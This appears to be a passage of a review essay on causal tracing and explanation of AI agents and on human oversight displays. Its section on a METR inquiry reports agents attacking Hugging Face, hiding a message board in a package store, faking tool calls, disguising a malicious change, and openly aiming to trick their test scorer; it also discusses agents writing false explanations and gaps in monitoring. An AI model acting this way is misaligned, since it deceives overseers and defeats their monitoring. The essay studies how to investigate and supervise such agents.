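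ρ = (v(A) − Σ v({a})) / v(A)

where the sum runs over the individual agents. Suppose any one of three buying agents would have placed a fraudulent order. Removing one of them changes nothing, but removing all three prevents the order, so ρ = (1 − 0)/1 = 1. If the order had needed all three agents in turn, removing any one would have prevented it, and ρ = (1 − 3)/1 = −2. A value near 1 therefore indicates that the harm came from the combination.

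Reruns would take too long for the live alarm, so it looks for the same pattern in the shape of the graph and can hold an action until a person approves it. But companies often run spare copies of an agent for reliability, and these produce the same shape in the graph. Sardianos and colleagues accept that without careful calibration the alarm could overwhelm operators or never go off.

They also limit what an investigator may claim from each level of evidence.

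| Level | Evidence | Permitted claim |
|---|---|---|
| E0 | An account that fits the trace | A hypothesis |
| E1 | A sealed record without gaps, from one witness | What the system recorded |
| E2 | E1, plus reruns that support the suspected cause | What caused the harm |
| E3 | E2, plus independent witnesses in separate organisations | Which person or organisation to name |

By this standard, every arrow in Graph of Trace is a hypothesis, even those the experts accepted. An investigator can reach E2 only if somebody arranged in advance to save the random seeds, settings, model version and tool responses from the original run, because the reruns need them. If a provider updates its model without notice, reruns may no longer reproduce the original agent, and the investigator should then make no causal claim. HANSARD keeps the codes for years, even if the content is gone, because EU law requires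 logs for only six months and a dispute may take longer to reach court.

### What an agent writes about its own reasons

HANSARD's graph includes an agent's explanation of its own reasoning as a node but gives it no causal arrows. If the buyer writes that it chose a battery for its long warranty, the graph records that sentence as something the buyer produced, without adding an arrow from the warranty to the order.

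Sardianos and colleagues justify this rule with earlier findings that language models' written reasoning does not reliably match what determined their behaviour. Claude 3.5 Haiku's false account of how it adds numbers is a harmless example. An agent that expects an investigation might also deliberately write an innocent explanation. Training a model against a program that monitors its reasoning can make that reasoning even less informative.

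The rule keeps out false arrows but may also exclude some true ones. A model continues from the text it has already written, so a sentence about the warranty can influence the order even if it misdescribes why the model first favoured that battery. An investigator could replace "long warranty" with "low price" in the saved reasoning and rerun the buyer from that point. If the order changed, an arrow from the sentence to the order would be as well supported as any other arrow tested by reruns, though this wouldn't show that the sentence accurately explained the buyer's choice.

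### What a later reconstruction needs

*DNative-Twin* (Pang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) examines what a company has to save to reconstruct an agent's decision. It compares two purchasing runs that both end in "approve". In one, the agent reads a current alert about the supplier, applies a valid policy, gets a successful response from the budget tool and sends its recommendation to an authorised manager. In the other, the alert is out of date, the budget tool times out and somebody overrides the process informally. Because the output is the same in both runs, the record has to show what the agent saw, what it did and who had the authority to approve the purchase.

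Their graph therefore has separate nodes for the agent's recommendation and the action that carries it out. It also records each policy's version and the conditions under which it applies, because an up-to-date rule for small purchases can still be the wrong rule for a large one. The seven arrows in the earlier table would not be enough for the battery order, because they leave out which version of the purchasing policy the buyer read, how much it could spend and what the ordering tool sent back.

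Pang and colleagues assess types of record rather than particular products. They rate ordinary agent traces as strong on model and tool steps but weak on authorisation and outcomes, and workflow logs as strong on the state of the process but weak on what the model did. They rate provenance records, which track where information came from, as strongest on versions of evidence.

DNative-Twin, a working program, copies the saved state into an isolated environment, reruns the decision, changes one condition and compares the two graphs. At a tool call, the program can reuse the old response, run a read-only copy of the tool or substitute a chosen failure. Reusing the old response tests how the agent handles what it originally received, while running the tool again can reveal that the tool's state has changed.

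The team tested the program on public logs of company purchasing and travel approvals. These logs contain no language-model prompts, so the team added the missing fields. It also introduced the faults itself, so the tests show how the program handles known types of faults, but not how often real agents produce them.

In one test, a tool timed out in 40 cases, but the graphs did not record the timeouts. The program compared the graphs and therefore classified all 40 cases as harmless. Another test, with 300 cases, measured how much additional records would help. In 90 of these cases, the correct answer was that there was not enough evidence to tell whether a difference mattered.

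| Information available | Unresolved cases identified |
|---|---|
| Graph only | 0 of 90 |
| Graph and saved replay conditions, including tool state | 60 of 90 |
| Graph, replay conditions and verification results | 90 of 90 |

The perfect score in the last row is less impressive than it looks because the team supplied the verification results along with the faults. Also, none of the 300 cases was critical, since the critical scenario required a travel request above 50,000 and none of the 30 requests in the test was that large. The graph's failure when used alone is the more useful result. A missing tool state leaves no trace in the graph's structure, so a reader has no reason to suspect anything is wrong.

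Information that nobody recorded is also hard to recover later. When Pang and colleagues had two separately prompted language models label 20 cases from the event log's text alone, the models agreed on only 55%.

Fifty cases rerun 30 times each under fixed settings followed the same path every time. The outside models DeepSeek and Kimi were less consistent, with exact-repeat rates between 70% and 96% across three tests. If a single rerun ends differently, the cause may therefore be ordinary variation in the model rather than the condition the investigator changed. The program built and checked the graphs for 5,000 cases in about 9 seconds on one computer.

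### What companies ask for

Elsayed and Jones (2026) interviewed ten AI governance practitioners and experts and surveyed 370 executives for *Agentic Explainability at Scale*. Both work for Credo AI, which sells AI governance software, so they have a commercial interest in the needs they describe.

Many of the practitioners' requests were more basic than asking why an agent acted. Nearly all the interviewees wanted an inventory of agents and their owners, since some companies have thousands of agents, many made by employees with no technical training. They also asked for "agent cards" listing each agent's purpose, tools, permissions and degree of autonomy, and for dependency graphs showing which agents and tools are connected. Engineers can draw a dependency graph before the agents run. Its arrows show which agents could call one another, while a trace graph shows the calls that happened.

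One fear was that agents would pass on their creators' access rights. A healthcare employee authorized to see patient records could create an agent and share it with a colleague who isn't, and the colleague could obtain the records through the agent. A trace graph would show the colleague calling the agent and the agent reading the records. The graph would also need to include each person's permissions at the time to show that this was a breach, and practitioners asked for that information.

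In the survey, 80.2% of the executives rated automatic blocks on policy violations as critical or highly critical, and 76.1% gave those ratings to audit trails of an agent's logic and sources. For human oversight of high-impact decisions, 40% chose "highly critical", but that figure leaves out those who chose "critical", so it can't be compared with the other two. The interviewees also wanted a "kill switch" for agents that drift from their goals. The study recorded what people believe they need and did not test whether any of these measures improves oversight.

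Practitioners particularly valued decision traces that include the agent's written chain of thought. Elsayed and Jones say these traces are useful for debugging because they show how the agent reached its decision. This view conflicts directly with HANSARD's rule. An engineer can reasonably start debugging from the agent's explanation, since a false lead wastes only some time, but an auditor who reports the same explanation as the cause could blame the wrong component or company.

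### Making sense of 70,000 messages

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes an inquiry for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. About 1,200 agents had sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. One person would need 175 hours to read just the roughly 63,000 messages that were not files, at ten seconds each.

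The investigators had to rebuild much of what a trace graph would have recorded at the time. The board held 1.2 million entries, most of them fragments of about 6,000 files. Programs identified these files and largely reassembled them. AI agents then searched the transcripts to find which agents had written and read particular messages. The investigators used these "wrote" and "read" connections to reconstruct what had happened.

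To check whether the transcripts were complete, they took 100 random messages and looked for the action that sent each one. They found the exact action for 93 and the probable sender for another six. An earlier set of about 285 transcripts covered only around 30% of the activity, so an investigation using only those transcripts could have missed most of the causes.

The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions. The investigators estimated them from moments when an agent saw the time, such as when it asked its computer for the date. In tests against known times, the median error was 12 seconds and 99.8% of estimates were within five minutes, but the largest error was about nine hours. Even a 12-second error can reverse the apparent order of two messages, and so the direction of the arrow between them.

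The investigators relied mainly on OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol to find out why the agents had acted as they did. It searched all the transcripts for twelve types of behaviour, such as helping other agents without clear benefit, and rated the examples by importance. Other AI agents followed up on these examples and produced more than a thousand pages of analysis. The investigation used about $400,000 of computing credits. Wijk and colleagues write that doing similar work by hand in the time available would have been "completely infeasible".

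The investigators took some time to notice mistakes in the analysis. One AI agent left out a large amount of data from an early figure, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The model also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about. In one case, an agent had made a malicious change sound innocent in its description, and the analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive. Hjalmar Wijk called the analysis "very credulous" in The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. A summary can thus bring an agent's account of its own reasons into an investigation, even if nobody intended to treat that account as evidence.

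GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them. According to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt had no strong reason to expect sabotage this time but thinks he probably will in the future.

The agents' written reasoning was still useful. In it, they often stated openly that they wanted to trick the program scoring their test, and many of their messages and actions were consistent with that aim. A search for signs that agents had manipulated their reasoning to fool the scorer found none, although GPT-5.6 Sol carried out that search too. Under HANSARD's rules, the agents' statements could suggest a motive, which the investigator would then have to test with reruns. Wijk and colleagues could not rerun the main model involved because OpenAI had deactivated it.

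The agents had also faked some of the tool calls in at least 96 transcripts, about 7%. The fakes that investigators found were small, obvious experiments, but a graph built from the transcripts would have included false "invoked" arrows. A HANSARD witness could make the same error if it logged only the command an agent appeared to send, so it would also have to record what the computer ran.

The message board would have been harder to detect. The agents had built it in a software package store that nobody had intended for communication, so a witness on the official message channel would have recorded none of its messages, and the numbering would have shown no gap. A witness on tool calls might have logged the requests to the store, but somebody would still have had to recognise them as messages. Sardianos and colleagues list unwatched channels among their unsolved problems, and say a company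 must identify its own unwatched channels before claiming its record is complete.

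## Whether operators decide better when they see the reasons

An investigator can spend days reconstructing a trace, but an operator may have only seconds to approve or stop an action. Seeing the reasons helps the operator only if it leads to a better choice. The StarCraft II study with 120 people and the CW-Net surveys tested the easier question of whether people could predict or explain a system's behaviour. Researchers studying the supervision of military vehicles have instead asked people to accept or reject a planner's advice and counted how often they chose correctly.

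### Appropriate reliance

Suppose the warehouse robot recommends turning back and waits for an operator to agree. There are four possible results.

| Robot's advice | Operator accepts | Operator rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Correct acceptance | Disuse |
| Wrong | Misuse | Correct rejection |

Reliance is appropriate when the operator accepts correct advice and rejects wrong advice. This section takes its names for the two mistakes, accepting wrong advice and rejecting correct advice, from *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use, but automation confidence information does not* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024). Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a system too much, which leads to misuse.

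An experiment has to report both rows of the table. If the advice is right 90% of the time, an operator who approves everything makes the right decision 90% of the time but catches no errors. A display that encouraged this could raise operators' trust, and perhaps their overall accuracy, while being useless for an audit.

### A planner for several unmanned vehicles

In 2014, Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory proposed a model of what an autonomous system should show its operator. Its three levels are based on the same theory of situation awareness as SAGAT, the method used in the larger CW-Net study. *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017) reviews the model and the first five studies of such displays.

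| Level | What the display adds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The plan, the current state and the goal | "A1 sector search on friendly boat" |
| 2 | The reasons for the plan | The weight of speed, coverage and each vehicle's capabilities |
| 3 | Projected outcomes and uncertainty | "It is uncertain how fog will affect speed" |

The best-known experiment is by Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*. Participants played an operator who sends a mixed group of unmanned vehicles on missions. For each mission, a software agent recommended Plan A and offered Plan B as its second choice. Everyone completed eight missions with each of three displays. The first showed the plan, the second added the reasons, and the third added uncertainty. The reasons appeared partly as a wheel with a wedge for each factor, which is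 in effect a simple local map with an arrow from each factor to the recommendation.

Plan A was wrong on three of every eight missions because of outside information, such as the commander's intent. For example, the agent might choose the fastest vehicle when the commander has just made staying hidden more important. An operator who sees a large wedge for speed can compare it directly with the commander's message, instead of having to work out from the plan alone what the agent overlooked.

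Bhaskara reports the rates for the second and third displays and their gains over the first. The remaining figures are calculated from these. The last column combines the two rates for a set of five right and three wrong recommendations.

| Display | Correct acceptances | Correct rejections | Right decisions out of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | 76% | 55% | 5.5 |
| Plan and reasons | 87% | 67% | 6.4 |
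| Plan, reasons and uncertainty | 89% | 81% | 6.9 |

People who saw only the plan did only slightly better than the five right decisions they would have made by always accepting Plan A. Showing reasons helped people accept right advice and reject wrong advice more often. Showing uncertainty mainly helped them reject wrong advice. They accepted right advice just as often, so it did not simply make them suspicious. Response time and workload did not differ between the displays.

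The results for trust were weaker. Participants trusted the agent's suggestions more with the fullest display than with the plan alone, but their trust with the middle display did not differ significantly from either. Their trust in how the agent analysed information did not change.

The agent's recommendations were sometimes wrong, but the information shown in support of them was always accurate, which favoured the displays. The experiment therefore measured how well people decide when they are given faithful reasons. It is weak evidence about a display like CW-Net's, whose labels may not match what its numbers measure, because an operator who checks a false reason carefully can still reach the wrong decision.

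### Where extra information stopped helping

The other studies in Bhaskara's review used different tasks, and more information did not always improve decisions. In an experiment by Julia Wright and colleagues (2016), participants guided a convoy while an agent suggested route changes. One version of the message gave only the suggestion, another added a reason such as dense fog, and a third added that the fog report was an hour old. People who saw the reason accepted fewer wrong suggestions than people who saw only the suggestion. This advantage disappeared when the message also included the report's age.

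Wright and colleagues thought that adding the report's age had created ambiguity. The age should be useful because fog may clear within an hour, but participants had no rule for how much weight to give it. Trust was lowest when the display gave only the reason, even though that display prevented the most misuse, and highest when it also gave the report's age. The pattern was slight (p = 0.046), but it is a reason not to choose a display by its trust ratings.

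The other experiments also found limits to the value of extra information:

| Task | Helpful addition | Further addition |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing routes for soldiers and a robot (Wright and colleagues, 2015) | With reasons, people used less fuel | With predicted resource use as well, they used more fuel than with reasons alone |
| Monitoring a robot that accompanies soldiers (Selkowitz and colleagues, 2016) | With predicted outcomes, people understood the robot better and trusted it more | With uncertainty as well, neither score was significantly higher than with less information |

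In the second task, SAGAT-style questions measured how well people understood the robot. *Effects of Agent Transparency on Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (Chen, Barnes and colleagues, 2017) also reports that adding uncertainty information did not raise trust further. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency* (2016), another test of an interface for managing unmanned vehicles, performance improved when the display included uncertainty information, although people seemed to find the interface less usable.

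These differences make it hard to recommend a particular amount of information. One experiment presented uncertainty as a sentence about fog and another as a half-transparent block, so a bad result may be due to the design of the display. Bhaskara also points out that none of the five studies measured whether the displays gave people a more accurate mental model. Researchers had assumed, but not tested, that transparency would improve decisions by making people's mental models more accurate.

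### Visible faults that people still missed

Tatasciore and colleagues ran a larger experiment with 131 students, who each completed 200 missions. On each mission, a program called the Recommender suggested one of two unmanned vehicles. Which vehicle was better depended on their travel times, fuel use and how easily others could detect them, how much each of these factors mattered, and conditions along the route such as rain. The Recommender was right on 75% of missions, and participants had 25 seconds to accept its suggestion or choose the other vehicle.

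For half the missions, the display showed the advice and the weight the Recommender had put on each capability. For the other half, it also showed the calculation, including the conditions the Recommender had counted, how much it had added or subtracted for each one, and the resulting scores.

This is close to the test that an audit tool needs, because the researchers planted faults and the fuller display showed them accurately. If the Recommender had failed to account for rain on the route, its chart lacked the rain symbol, and if it had misestimated the rain's effect, the chart showed the wrong number. Some correct recommendations also contained a harmless error, so rejecting the advice whenever there was a mistake would not always have been right.

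The first six rows of the table are the averages that Tatasciore and colleagues report. The last row combines the two rates for a recommender that is right 75% of the time.

| Measure | Basic display | Display with the calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 86% | 91% |
| Wrong advice rejected | 72% | 73% |
| Time for a correct decision | 11.7 seconds | 10.7 seconds |
| Workload (1–10) | 4.52 | 4.24 |
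| Trust (1–5) | 2.41 | 2.60 |
| Usability (0–100) | 57.6 | 61.1 |
| Right decisions out of 100 | 82.5 | 86.5 |

Every measure improved significantly except the rejection of wrong advice. Participants trusted the Recommender more and used it more accurately, but they accepted about 7 of every 25 wrong recommendations with either display. During practice missions without advice, they had chosen the right vehicle 83% of the time, in about 14 seconds. Advice with the basic display therefore saved time without improving their accuracy, although they had less experience during the practice missions.

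One possible explanation is that the basic display made people do the calculation themselves, while the fuller one let them read the Recommender's version. Reading is quicker and works well for confirming correct advice. But to notice that rain is missing from a chart, people have to look at the map and know what the chart should contain. A display could make such omissions visible by listing the conditions on the route that the Recommender had not counted.

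Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people tell two types of case apart, separates skill from willingness to agree. Let H be the share of right advice that people accept and F the share of wrong advice that they accept. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

where z converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve. A larger d′ means that people distinguish right from wrong advice better, and a negative c means that they lean towards agreeing. With the fuller display, average d′ rose from 1.81 to 2.15, while c moved from −0.25 to −0.39. Participants became better at telling the cases apart, but also readier to agree. The second change cancelled most of the benefit for catching errors. With the improved skill and the original willingness to agree, they would have rejected about 77% of wrong advice instead of 73%.

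A readiness to agree is not always a fault. If a share p of the advice is right, and accepting wrong advice costs k times as much as rejecting right advice, the best value of c is

c* = ln[k(1 − p)/p] / d′

For the fuller display, p is 0.75 and d′ is 2.15. If both mistakes are equally bad, c* is −0.51, so the participants should have agreed even more often than they did. At k = 3, c* is zero and they should not have leaned either way. At higher values of k, they should have leaned towards rejecting. Sending the slower of two vehicles might do little harm, but k is much larger when an operator is deciding whether to approve the deletion of a company's records.

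### How trust can rise while people catch fewer errors

In that experiment, people caught errors at about the same rate with either display. In an earlier one by Adella Bhaskara and colleagues (2021), a more transparent display led people to reject less wrong advice and made them worse at telling right advice from wrong, as Tatasciore and colleagues report. A display can reduce error detection even when overall accuracy improves. Suppose an operator receives 100 recommendations, of which 80 are right:

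| | Without reasons | With reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 64 of 80 | 76 of 80 |
| Wrong advice rejected | 14 of 20 | 9 of 20 |
| Right decisions | 78 | 85 |
| Recommendations accepted | 70 | 87 |

When operators see the reasons, they accept more advice, would probably report more trust, and make seven more right decisions. They reject 12 fewer correct recommendations but accept five more wrong ones. The display therefore does more harm than good if accepting a wrong recommendation is more than 12/5 = 2.4 times as harmful as rejecting a correct one. A company that measured only trust and overall accuracy would count the display as a success either way.

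A system's statement of its own confidence can have a similar effect. About half of Tatasciore and colleagues' participants also saw whether the Recommender was "highly" or "somewhat" confident. They knew from training that "highly" meant 90% and "somewhat" meant 60%, and these figures were accurate. The label made no difference to how well people used the advice across all missions, but it shifted their decisions on individual missions.

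| Label | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected | Time for a correct decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somewhat confident | 87% | 74% | 12.0 seconds |
| Highly confident | 91% | 64% | 10.3 seconds |

People reasonably checked less when the Recommender was more likely to be right, but this hurt them on the few missions where it gave a wrong answer with high confidence. The researchers had hoped that showing the calculation would protect people on those missions, but found no evidence that it changed the label's effect. This matters for a live causal map because many displays put a percentage next to each factor, and a program can report high confidence because it has missed something.

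### A causal graph that people can change

Participants in these experiments could only read the reasons they were shown. *Outcome-Explorer* (Hoque and Mueller, 2021) presents a display that people can experiment with. It shows a structural causal model as a graph, with a dial on each input and a bar for the outcome. In a model of house prices, for example, a district's motorway access and level of industry affect its property tax, which affects prices.

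When a user sets the property tax by hand, the arrows into it fade. Setting the tax is an intervention, like forcing the warehouse robot's lamp on. Factors that affect the price only through the tax then stop affecting it, and the user can see why. The graph is also the model that makes the predictions, so the explanation does not depend on a surrogate model.

Hoque and Mueller compared the graph with SHAP charts in a study of 18 people without machine learning expertise. Everyone used both displays, one with housing data and the other with diabetes data, in varying order. The predictions in both displays came from the same causal model. In the housing task, participants might start with a district where homes cost $35,000 and be asked to lower the price to $25,000 with as few and as small changes as possible. The researchers chose this task because earlier work suggested that people's ability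 to predict a system's output is a poor guide to how well they decide with it.

| Average number of changes | SHAP charts | Causal graph |
|---|---|---|
| To variables with no effect on the outcome | 5.68 | 3.00 |
| To all variables | 12.74 | 10.21 |

The difference was statistically significant in the first row but not in the total. Participants did not finish significantly faster either. They rated their understanding at 6.11 out of 7 with the graph and 4.34 with SHAP, but trusted the two about equally. Several mentioned bad experiences with automated systems, which the researchers thought one session was unlikely to overcome.

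Participants learned from the graph which dials had no effect, partly because the faded arrows made this plain. The SHAP chart also gave those variables zero importance, but participants kept changing them in case they mattered later or had an indirect effect. An advantage of drawing the arrows is that they ruled out these possibilities, which the chart left open.

The graph did less to help people choose among the variables that mattered. Hoque and Mueller suggest that the total number of changes hardly fell because participants spent the effort they saved on exploring those variables. But participants made 7.06 useful changes with SHAP and 7.21 with the graph (the second row of the table minus the first), so there was little extra exploration. The result supports the narrower claim that the graph cut wasted steps.

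The study also included no wrong advice for participants to reject. Hoque and Mueller limited the graphs to about nine variables, and participants worked at their own pace. An operator could use such a graph before a shift to learn how a system behaves, but turning its dials while a vehicle is moving would be much harder.

### Novices, experts and the cost of looking

Whether a display helps may also depend on who uses it. Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues (2021), in *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming*, had people work with a software partner on a building task in Minecraft. In one condition, participants could see the partner's policy as a decision tree. The explanations made people more aware of what the partner was doing. Novices benefited from some explanation, although the mental effort of using it could reduce the gain, but experts performed worse with explanations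 than without.

The researchers think the explanation took up experts' attention, and the experts learned little they needed from it. In the convoy experiment, by contrast, the extra detail led people to accept more wrong suggestions. In a shared task, an explanation can take time from the work even if the reader understands it perfectly.

Experts can also benefit from transparency, however. Tatasciore and colleagues cite experiments with experts in supervising automated driving, manoeuvring soldiers, controlling nuclear plants and navigating ships, and say that they generally performed better with more transparent systems. In such jobs, the display may contain information the expert needs and cannot get elsewhere, whereas an expert Minecraft player can often tell what a partner is doing by watching it.

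### The argument over live displays

A live display can help operators change what happens, while an explanation after the event comes too late. In Mercado and colleagues' experiment, operators made better decisions when they saw the reasons, and took no longer to make them. In the later experiment with the Recommender, operators who saw the reasons made correct decisions faster. A live display can also reveal a fault that isn't apparent from the system's behaviour, as CW-Net's low cyclist reading did.

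One objection is that people who supervise a machine have other things to do. Most of the experiments above used moderate time limits or none, and the Recommender's users had only one task. Tatasciore and colleagues urge care with transparency where operators must decide quickly, as in ship navigation. In Chen's original model, an operator in a hurry might need only the plan and its projected outcome. Showing only those would leave out the reasons, which most reliably improved decisions, and nobody had tested this approach at the time of Bhaskara's review.

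*Explainability in Automated Driving* (Rakotonirainy, Zadeh and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a car should explain itself only when the driver needs it to. It cites a 2023 study in which drivers preferred explanations only in critical situations. It also cites a 2025 study of explanations at different levels of situation awareness, in which explaining what detected objects meant for the car's behaviour produced the most trust but also increased mental workload. This differs from the experiments on military planners, where workload did not rise, perhaps because a driver has to read the explanation while following the traffic.

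Their framework estimates what the driver has noticed, for example by tracking or predicting where the driver looks. If the car slows for a pedestrian, an explanation is redundant when the driver has already seen the pedestrian, but could prevent a mistake otherwise. The system could also give an explanation when the car behaves unexpectedly or when something strange, such as a mattress, is on the road.

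This would reduce the load, but it works best when the car has information the driver lacks. In CW-Net's cyclist test, the driver had seen the cyclist, the planner had no information about one, and the car stopped as the driver expected. None of the framework's triggers would clearly have applied, even though this was when the driver most needed to know what the planner was missing. A display that shows no explanation in ordinary situations therefore needs a separate check for things the driver can see that are missing from the planner's information.

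Rakotonirainy and colleagues have not yet tested whether their approach improves drivers' decisions. They have recorded 37 experienced drivers explaining their own driving, and are turning the patterns in those recordings into templates for the car's explanations. Explanations modelled on human reasons should sound natural, but they could be plausible without reflecting how the car decided. A test would need to include some drives on which the template gave the wrong reason.

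The other main objection is that people may take the presence of reasons as evidence that the advice is good, and check it less. Supporters of live displays can reply that participants in the Recommender experiment made better decisions overall and caught as many errors as before. That reply is fair where errors are common and minor, but weaker for the supervision of capable AI agents, which may need an operator mainly for rare and serious mistakes.

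The agents in these experiments were wrong on 25% to 38% of missions. Suppose an AI agent is wrong much less often, on 5 of the 1,000 actions it submits for approval, and its operator performs as well as the Recommender's users did with the fuller display. The operator would catch about 4 of the wrong actions (0.73 × 5) and needlessly reject about 90 of the right ones (0.09 × 995). Only about 4% of the rejections would be justified, and an operator who saw this record would probably start to approve almost everything.

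An experiment by Gegoff and colleagues (2023) suggests that showing operators the reasons would not stop them from accepting wrong advice from a highly reliable system. According to Tatasciore and colleagues, a more transparent display helped people reject wrong advice when the system was unreliable, but not when it was highly reliable. The researchers thought people might not have examined the reasons closely enough when the system was usually right. A company could ask for approval only of actions whose effects are hard to reverse, which would give the operator more time for each one. It could also plant wrong actions in a simulated version of the work and measure how many its operators reject.

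### What the EU AI Act asks for

The European Union's AI Act (2024) sets rules for "high-risk" systems, including many used in hiring, credit decisions and critical infrastructure. Two of its articles deal directly with records and operators.

Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help people identify situations in which the system may pose a risk, monitor it after it goes on sale and follow its operation in use. The article does not list what each entry must contain for most systems, but logs for remote biometric identification, such as finding a face in a crowd, must include the time of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who checked the result.

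A log could comply with Article 12 without supporting a causal claim, because the article does not expressly require the log to record everything an investigator needs to rerun an agent's decision.

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to:

- understand the system's capacities and limits, and notice when it behaves abnormally
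- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly, taking into account the interpretation tools available
- decide not to use the system, or override its output
- stop it safely.

The second item requires awareness, but the Recommender's users show why awareness may not be enough. They learned in training that the program was only reasonably reliable and might not always recommend the best plan, and after each mission they found out whether it had been right. They still accepted more than a quarter of its wrong advice.

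These duties do not apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment that took effect in July 2026 moved them to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, and to 2 August 2028 for AI that forms part of products already covered by EU safety law. The Act excludes systems used solely for military purposes, so it would not cover a military version of the planners in these experiments. For cars, it leaves most such requirements to separate EU rules on vehicle approval.

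Article 13 requires systems to be transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output. The systems' instructions must also describe, where applicable, any technical means of explaining it. Article 86 gives some people a right to an explanation of the role a listed high-risk system played in a decision that significantly affects them, and of the main elements of that decision. This right belongs to the person affected, such as a rejected loan applicant, and not to the operator, who needs the explanation before the decision takes effect. Neither article requires a causal map or mentions causes, though Article 13 comes closer.

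Explaining the "main elements" of a decision arguably requires saying what influenced it, in which case a list of factors that merely correlate with the outcome would not be enough. The wording does not settle this. A provider could also try to satisfy Article 14 by displaying reasons, but the article requires effective oversight and does not say how to measure it. The rate at which trained operators reject wrong outputs would be more direct evidence of effective oversight than the display itself, but the Act sets no minimum rate.

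## Why complex policies are hard to draw as a graph

The displays that helped people make better decisions were small. Hoque and Mueller kept their graphs to about nine variables, and the Recommender compared vehicles on three capabilities. A policy that drives a car or commands units in a strategy game may respond to thousands of quantities. Such a policy is hard to draw because of the number of possible arrows, the choice of nodes, different maps that fit the same evidence, and changes over time.

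### Too many arrows to read

A causal map of n variables can have up to n(n − 1) arrows, because each variable could point to any of the others. That is 182 arrows for 14 variables and 39,800 for 200. The MicroRTS agent receives 6,912 numbers describing the board, so a map of them could have about 48 million. Most possible arrows don't belong in the map, but even if only 1% did, a reader of the 200-variable map would have 398 arrows to follow.

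*A Visual Analytics Approach for Exploratory Causal Analysis* (Xie, Du and Wu, 2020) presents Causality Explorer, an early design for large graphs. It was built for analysts who study tables of data, such as visits to an online shop, but autonomous policies pose the same drawing problem. A search program adds arrows one at a time, each time choosing the one that most improves a score, and then removes arrows in the same way. The score rewards a good fit to the data and penalises complexity.

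The display places every cause above its effects, so the lines between them don't need arrowheads. It saves space in three ways, each of which can hide information.

| Technique | What Causality Explorer does | What a reader can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering | Keeps only the nodes causally related to a chosen outcome | Side effects on other outcomes |
| Grouping | Merges a chain of nodes into one if the chain has no links to other nodes | The step at which the chain might break |
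| Zooming | Replaces an arrow that skips a layer with a small symbol, and gives details when the user points at the node | A direct cause |

Filtering reduced the graph the most. One dataset had 32 variables for each of 10,000 shop visits, and selecting "purchase" left seven nodes. The analysts had also asked to see side effects, such as a drop in loyalty caused by a campaign that raises sales. A graph of the causes of purchases could easily omit loyalty, so Causality Explorer has separate charts that show how an intervention would change every variable.

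A study of 3,500 college students shows how readers can miss an important influence when a graph hides arrows. Analysts were using the graph to find out why students dropped out. It showed an arrow from failed exams to student status, but replaced the arrows from grades and from the student's major with two symbols, so readers had to point at the node to see them. The arrow from the major surprised the analysts, so they investigated it. When they set every student's major to a special class for people with high entrance marks, the predicted dropout rate rose from 1.3% to 7%.

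That rise was calculated from the learned graph, not measured by moving students. Membership in the class is also not random, so some unrecorded trait of those students might explain their dropout rate.

The thickness of each arrow shows how much the graph's score depends on that arrow. Readers could mistake this for the size of the effect, but with enough data even a weak influence gets a thick line. The largest graph Xie and colleagues drew had 100 nodes and 186 arrows, fewer than 2% of the 9,900 possible. Their evidence that people can use such graphs comes from two case studies, one with analysts who had helped develop the tool. They did not measure how often users missed a hidden arrow.

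### Nodes that merge different causes

Grouping nodes can also make a map false. Suppose a robot normally drives at 1 metre per second. It slows to 0.5 when a worker is ahead of it, and speeds up to 1.5 when a worker is behind it, to get out of the way. If A and B are 1 when a worker is ahead or behind, and there is never a worker in both places, its speed is

V = 1 − 0.5A + 0.5B

A mapmaker might simplify the diagram by merging A and B into a single node, N, for "worker nearby". If half the workers in the log were ahead and half behind, the average speed with a worker nearby is 1 metre per second, the same as with no worker nearby. A map fitted to those averages has no arrow from N to V, so merging the nodes hides the real effects of A and B on speed.

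If 80% of the workers are ahead of the robot, the average speed is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1.5 = 0.7 metres per second. The map then shows that a nearby worker slows the robot by 0.3 metres per second. This is wrong on every trip, and when the worker is behind the robot, the robot speeds up instead of slowing down.

Causal abstraction is the theory of when a coarse map is safe to use in place of a detailed one. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, state the condition as

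τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

L is the detailed system, H is the coarse map, and i is an intervention on L. "Run" means solving the equations to get every variable's value. The function ω translates interventions on L into interventions on H, and τ translates the resulting values of L into values of H. An analyst can intervene on L and then translate the result, or translate the intervention and apply it to H. If H is a correct abstraction of L, both routes give the same answer for every intervention that ω covers.

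The robot's coarse map fails this test. Placing a worker ahead of the robot and placing one behind it both translate into N = 1, but the robot's speed is 0.5 in the first case and 1.5 in the second, so no equation with N as its only input can give both speeds.

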